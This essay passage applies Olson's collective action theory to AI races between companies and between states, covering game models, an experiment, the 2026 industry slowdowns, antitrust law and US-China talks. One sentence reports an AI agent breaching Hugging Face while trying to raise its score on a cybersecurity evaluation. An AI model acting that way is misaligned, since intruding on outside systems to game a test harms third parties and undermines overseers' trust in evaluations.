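Competing AI companies may not hold each other to restraint even if they can. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only at high risk. Faster safety research helps, but a race remains possible even if that research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

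Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that develops a stronger model internally can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress transparency about what companies have built but not released. Their result applies to two firms that watch each other closely, and a larger number of firms would probably be harder to watch.

### An experimental race

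In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 online participants as competing companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied.

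A player who won or tied could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The table shows a player's expected points, calculated from these rules, for a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does |
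|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who never makes one, so each player is strongly tempted to take a little more risk than the other. At the two higher risk levels, both lose heavily if they keep giving in.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people play more safely when the maximum risk is 90 percent instead of 60, and whether cautious people choose Unsafe less often. They found neither effect. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

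The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds that the player would choose Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead did not reduce the odds at all.

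The experiment tests only part of the problem AI companies face, because a player's recklessness endangers nobody else. It suggests that people match a rival's risk-taking even when they alone would bear the consequences. It could not show whether they would hold back to protect others or take even more risk when others share the harm.

### The slowdowns of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The count later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies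 to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Olson's theory can easily explain the statement. Signing required little sacrifice, and the signatories asked for a system that would cover everyone instead of promising to slow down on their own. The pauses that some companies made are a better test of the theory.

OpenAI paused training that summer after an AI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause. Altman later said on a podcast that AI development might need to slow to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the industry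 needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, not separate decisions by each company.

In November, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. It had earlier suggested that a pause would hold only if all the leading companies took part and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress in capabilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

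Six weeks is a small fraction of the time some forecasters think is needed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Other companies were not obliged to stop while Anthropic waited.

Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes give up time in a close race, which counts against the simplest reading of Olson. But he firmly predicted failure only for latent groups, not small ones. Anthropic also had private reasons to wait. It wanted to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and stolen weights could help its competitors. OpenAI likewise paused when its own systems needed attention. A long and expensive slowdown that rivals matched without threat of punishment would be much stronger evidence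 against Olson.

### Monitoring and penalties

Companies could agree on rules in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop some of its work and other developers should stop related work. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. It is hard to make companies do this when a pause is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

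The chemical industry offers a discouraging precedent. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main US trade association adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to the code, but the association did not punish those that fell behind. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants, allowing for size and type of business, and found that members improved more slowly than nonmembers. This makes it hard to argue that the code made members do better than their competitors, though it doesn't prove that the code made them worse, since the companies that joined differed from those that did not.

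King and Lenox could measure this because US law requires plants to report their toxic emissions. Outsiders have no comparable figure for the risk an AI company creates. One alternative is to put evaluators inside the companies. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei included this among his principles for AI legislation in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, and proposed giving the evaluators access like that of employees.

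Amodei compares METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to bank examiners in its monitoring of Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Karpf also doubts that a company can restrain itself against its commercial interests, and notes that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

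Karpf's objection is strong, but monitoring can help even without official penalties. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the penalty for breaking away is that the rival starts racing too, which is a stronger deterrent if the rival finds out quickly. Evaluators could provide that information by reporting how fast each company is advancing as well as how safe its models are. But this penalty raises the risk for everyone, whereas the communities that Ostrom studied could fine one offender and continue protecting the forest.

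### The antitrust problem

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to hold back output or raise prices, and a joint slowdown would look much like Olson's example of firms restricting output. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence.

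Askell and colleagues distinguish between agreeing on a minimum level of safety and agreeing not to compete. Companies could promise to run the same tests and still try to build better products than each other. The distinction works less well for a slowdown, because speed is one of the main things AI companies compete on.

A legal exemption for safety agreements would remove the threat of prosecution. It would also give the largest companies a lawful reason to discuss their plans, and a slowdown could protect their lead from newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect existing firms and their profits. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, consolidation can reduce risk, but antitrust authorities usually try to prevent consolidation. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only specific safety measures and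 let a public authority reject agreements that served mainly to keep competitors out.

A company that slows down on its own mostly avoids this problem because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone. The same is true of the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each sets its pace by responding to what it sees the other do.

### Lobbying for common rules

The same companies can act together much more easily when they ask governments for something they all want. A law that binds every developer is an inclusive good for those that would like to be more careful, because none of them falls behind by obeying it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This could explain why some executives call for rules while spending billions to compete.

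Companies that expect to gain from a race have just as much reason to lobby against such rules. Olson's special-interest theory implies that a few large AI developers can fund lobbying for or against the rules without selective incentives, while the public, which bears most of the risk, stays unorganized.

The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull disputes the general claim behind that prediction. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he used cases from consumer credit, retailing, medicines and farming in several countries to argue that diffuse interests often win. He thinks the hard part of influencing policy is convincing lawmakers that a demand is legitimate, which is harder for narrow interests because people suspect them of serving themselves. Consumers can win without a mass organization if activists, officials or some companies take up their cause. Trumbull's cases show that this happens,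 but not how often, because he did not choose them at random.

In one example from AI policy, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, even though several large technology companies had supported the freeze. The public had help from state governors and attorneys general, who wanted to keep their own powers. The industry was also divided, since Amodei had publicly opposed the freeze.

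## Does the theory explain inaction by governments and whole societies?

AI companies can ask a government to bind them all to the same rules. Governments have no higher authority to ask, so any limit on AI that covers several countries has to come from the countries themselves. Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser studied a similar problem in military alliances the year after Olson's book came out.

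### Why large allies pay more

An army that deters a common enemy is a collective good for allies. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagine two allies that differ only in size. Big Atlantis has twice the population and income of Little Atlantis, and at first both spend the same share of their income on defence. One more unit of defence costs each country the same, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, which has twice as much to protect. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, so the shares will not stay equal. Their total spending is also too small, because each country ignores what its spending is worth to its ally.

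Olson and Zeckhauser tested whether larger NATO members spent a greater share of their national product on defence, using the 14 members with significant forces in 1964. The United States spent 9 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between a country's size and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal was an exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share, 7.7 percent, and it was using troops to suppress an independence movement in Angola. A country is less tempted to free ride when its forces also serve its private ends. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who distrust each other may end up better armed than allies who agree on everything.

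NATO's shared pipelines and depots were a better test, because the allies had negotiated in advance what percentage of the cost each would pay. The larger countries paid a smaller share of their income than the smaller ones did. This suggests that the payment rule matters. With fixed percentages, a country that pays a tenth of the cost gets ten dollars' worth of the good for every dollar it spends, so it has much less reason to stop paying too soon. But the smaller countries also had private reasons to pay, since many of the facilities stood on their land.

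The link between size and spending did not last. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, review studies that found almost no sign of it after about 1967, and they found little themselves for 1999 to 2009. They explain the change by a shift in strategy. NATO had relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which protected all its members at once. From 1967 it also planned to answer smaller attacks with conventional troops. This made defence partly a private good, because troops protect the country where they are stationed more than they protect distant allies.

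Allies may still free ride even if the largest does not pay the largest share. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) estimates that when all other members permanently raise their spending by 1 percent, a member cuts its own by 0.21 to 0.31 percent over 15 years. Free riding on this scale would offset only part of the increase.

By 2026 the old pattern had partly reversed. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicted that five allies would spend at least 3.5 percent of their national product on core defence that year. News.at's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026) lists them as Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Four of them border Russia, and Greece has a long rivalry with Turkey. Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for such cases, since they expected a country on the enemy's border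 to value defence more. But such differences make a country's size a poor predictor of whether it will pay for a shared good.

### AI safety as several goods

Safer AI also benefits people outside the country that pays for it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that countries and companies will therefore underinvest in safety. They add that a great power might gain enough from some safety measures to pay for them alone, like the largest member of one of Olson's privileged groups. They also warn that calling safety a global responsibility can make the few countries and companies that build advanced AI less accountable for it.

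"AI safety" covers several goods, and contributions to them combine in different ways. Some research is a best-shot good, because everyone can use a breakthrough once somebody makes it. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, mathematically proving that a system behaves as specified. A rich state could fund such work for its own benefit but might not share the results. Research that helps people understand or control a model can also help them build a more capable one, so a state may want to keep it from rivals. Test methods and accident-response procedures are easier to share.

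Containing dangerous AI systems is closer to a weakest-link good, since an uncontrolled system could cause harm far from where it was built. But a country may gain a lead by loosening its controls on AI, whereas it gains little from a careless quarantine. Paying for monitoring in poorer countries will not help if the least careful country is one of the leading developers.

Verification combines several of these problems. A single team could invent a device that shows how a data centre is using its chips without revealing secrets. Inspections depend on their weakest point, because inspectors who visit nine of a country's ten largest data centres cannot rule out a violation in the tenth. States' contributions to the running costs add up. Olson and Zeckhauser's fixed percentages would suit an inspectorate, although the two were not writing about AI. Each state's contribution could trigger contributions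 from the others.

### Are states in a prisoner's dilemma?

Paying for inspectors is a minor problem if states would rather race than stop. The dispute is about whether a state would still want to race if it knew its rivals had stopped.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost $c$, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. If only one is careful, its chance falls to $x$. Accelerating against a careful rival pays when

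$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

The left side is the increase in a country's chance of winning, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is one quarter, so the left side equals 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Careful | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
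| 30 | Careful | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the shared loss is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 30, it is an assurance game. The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results. In both games, a country does better by accelerating if its rival does, because it will suffer the shared loss anyway.

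Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Careful development is then easier to sustain if it brings better returns before AGI arrives. These returns matter less when AGI is likely to arrive soon, so two countries in a prisoner's dilemma may find it harder to cooperate as the end of the race approaches.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the case for an assurance game more directly. Suppose that winning with a controllable system is worth $W$, that losing control of it costs everyone $D$, and that this happens with probability $q$. If neither side builds the system, nothing changes. A state whose rival has stopped gains from building only if $(1-q)W$ is greater than $qD$, which means that

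$$q < \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that trusts its rival to stop should stop too whenever the risk of losing control is above 10 percent. Some opponents of a treaty say the risk would have to be well above 50 percent before states would cooperate, which is true only if a state thinks winning is at least as good as losing control is bad.

This condition does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. Even if a rival's victory would be terrible, that is no reason to race against a rival that has stopped. The danger does give reason to doubt that the rival has stopped, which is why the essay treats verification as the hard part.

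Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state may gain even by pausing alone. In their model of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities), racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if that state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. The table applies their formulas to two equally advanced states when the loser gets nothing and a small technical edge matters a great deal.

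| Harm from catastrophe, compared with the value of winning safely | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times as large | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Both race, or both pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause |

Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Neither of the other models has this result, because in both, a state that stops alone does not reduce the risk from its rival. In Olson's terms, a state that gains by stopping alone makes the pair a privileged group.

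If one state is ahead, it has more reason to pause and the other has more reason to race. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. When catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader then bears the burden of restraint, much as the largest ally in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory pays for most of the defence.

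The model probably makes a pause look too attractive, because it assumes that pausing removes the risk completely. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of their evidence of government action comes from 2023 and 2024. Their evidence includes an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI is much harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate, violations are hard to detect, and it promises both wealth and military power. These are good reasons to expect that an agreement would be hard to verify, but they do not show that a state would want to break an agreement its rival was keeping, which is a condition in Dasdan's definition of a structural tragedy. Dasdan's main example is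 the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But drones mainly endanger the enemy, while an uncontrolled AI system would also endanger the country that built it.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what governments believe. Two governments could accept the same threshold of 10 percent, but if one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first would race even if the second stopped. All three models in which cooperation is possible assume that both sides assess the risk in the same way.

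### What the US and China have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

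None of this shows which game the two countries are playing. Talking requires little of either country, so they might do it even in a prisoner's dilemma. Talks can help more in an assurance game, because each side mainly needs to know what the other believes and intends. An incident channel could help with that if the governments used it to share evidence of dangerous behaviour in their own systems. Neither government has promised to slow development or to let the other inspect its data centres. If both kept to a verified limit without threatening to punish each other, that would be strong evidence that they are in an assurance game.

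### Why a society may fail to fix its own problems

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since US leaders face elections every few years and may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interests. Domestic politics can therefore keep a government from acting even when no other country is preventing it.

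In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, gave three reasons why a society may leave an obvious problem unsolved:

- The people who make the decision may gain little from making it well.
- They may be unable to learn what they need to know, even though someone else knows it.
- Society may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would gain by moving together to a different stable state.

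Yudkowsky's main example concerns babies whom hospitals fed through a vein because their intestines could not absorb food. The standard American formula contained soybean oil, and some of the babies developed fatal liver damage. A formula made with fish oil was available in Europe and seemed safer, but American regulators had not approved it when his book came out. They approved it in 2018 for children who already had the liver disease, but noted that nobody had shown that it prevents the disease. The harm caused by the delay is therefore less certain than Yudkowsky suggests.

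Yudkowsky uses the case to show how several failures can make one another harder to fix. Parents would prefer a hospital where more babies survive, but hospitals do not publish the figures parents would need to find one. Researchers could do more to test the better formula, but their careers depend on publishing in prestigious journals, not on whether babies live. A new journal with better priorities would struggle to attract them, because employers respect the journals that publish the best papers, and researchers therefore send their best papers there.

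Olson's free riding explains only part of this inaction. A large trial is a collective good, because every hospital can use the results whether or not it helped to pay. The families are also too few and scattered to form a strong lobby, like Olson's forgotten groups. But an official with the power to approve a formula does not need anyone else to contribute, so free riding does not explain why that official decides badly. It can help explain why voters do not watch the official more closely, just as it can help explain why small shareholders rarely dismiss bad managers.

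The theory also does not explain why parents cannot judge a hospital. A seller who knows more than a buyer can mislead him even if they are the only two people in the market. Free riding contributes to the problem only if many parents would benefit from better figures on hospitals and each leaves it to the others to collect them.

The journal case is an assurance game. A scientist who keeps submitting to the old journals would gladly switch if everyone else did, and she is not free riding on others' contributions. Members of Olson's large groups would not contribute even if everyone else did, so his standard case has no better stable state to move to and does not strictly fit Yudkowsky's third category.

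Each failure needs its own remedy. Universities could help scientists switch journals by announcing a common date. If a government neglects AI safety because its officials expect to leave office before anything goes wrong, a treaty with other countries would do little to change that. Those officials need a reason to care about what happens later.

The software engineer Martin Sustrik replied to Yudkowsky that real communities often escape such traps, citing Ostrom's research. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, who used to fight over the best places to set their nets. After years of trial and error, they drew up a list of sites far enough apart that the nets would not block each other. Each September they assigned the sites by lot. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone had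 a turn at the best places. The fishers hardly needed guards, because anyone who took the wrong site would meet the person whose turn it was.

Sustrik's reply is a good argument that a bad equilibrium need not be permanent, but it is less encouraging about AI. The fishers could see a cheat at once and try a new rule the following year, whereas governments may not see what happens inside a rival's data centre or get a second chance after a catastrophe. Still, an AI treaty could borrow from the Alanya rules by aiming to make each country's violations visible to the rival with the most reason to object.

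Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection in *Meditations on Mot*, a response to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on coordination failure, *Meditations on Moloch*. People can blame almost any bad outcome on a lack of coordination, since it would have been avoidable if everyone had acted together. This sounds like an explanation even when it adds nothing to the fact that things went badly.

This is a fair criticism of much writing about AI. Saying that humanity cannot coordinate on AI explains little unless the writer also says who would have to act, what each would gain by refusing, and whether they would still refuse if the others agreed. Olson's theory is less vulnerable to this criticism because he answered these questions for particular groups and, in the case of the National Farmers Organization, named a result that would count against the theory.
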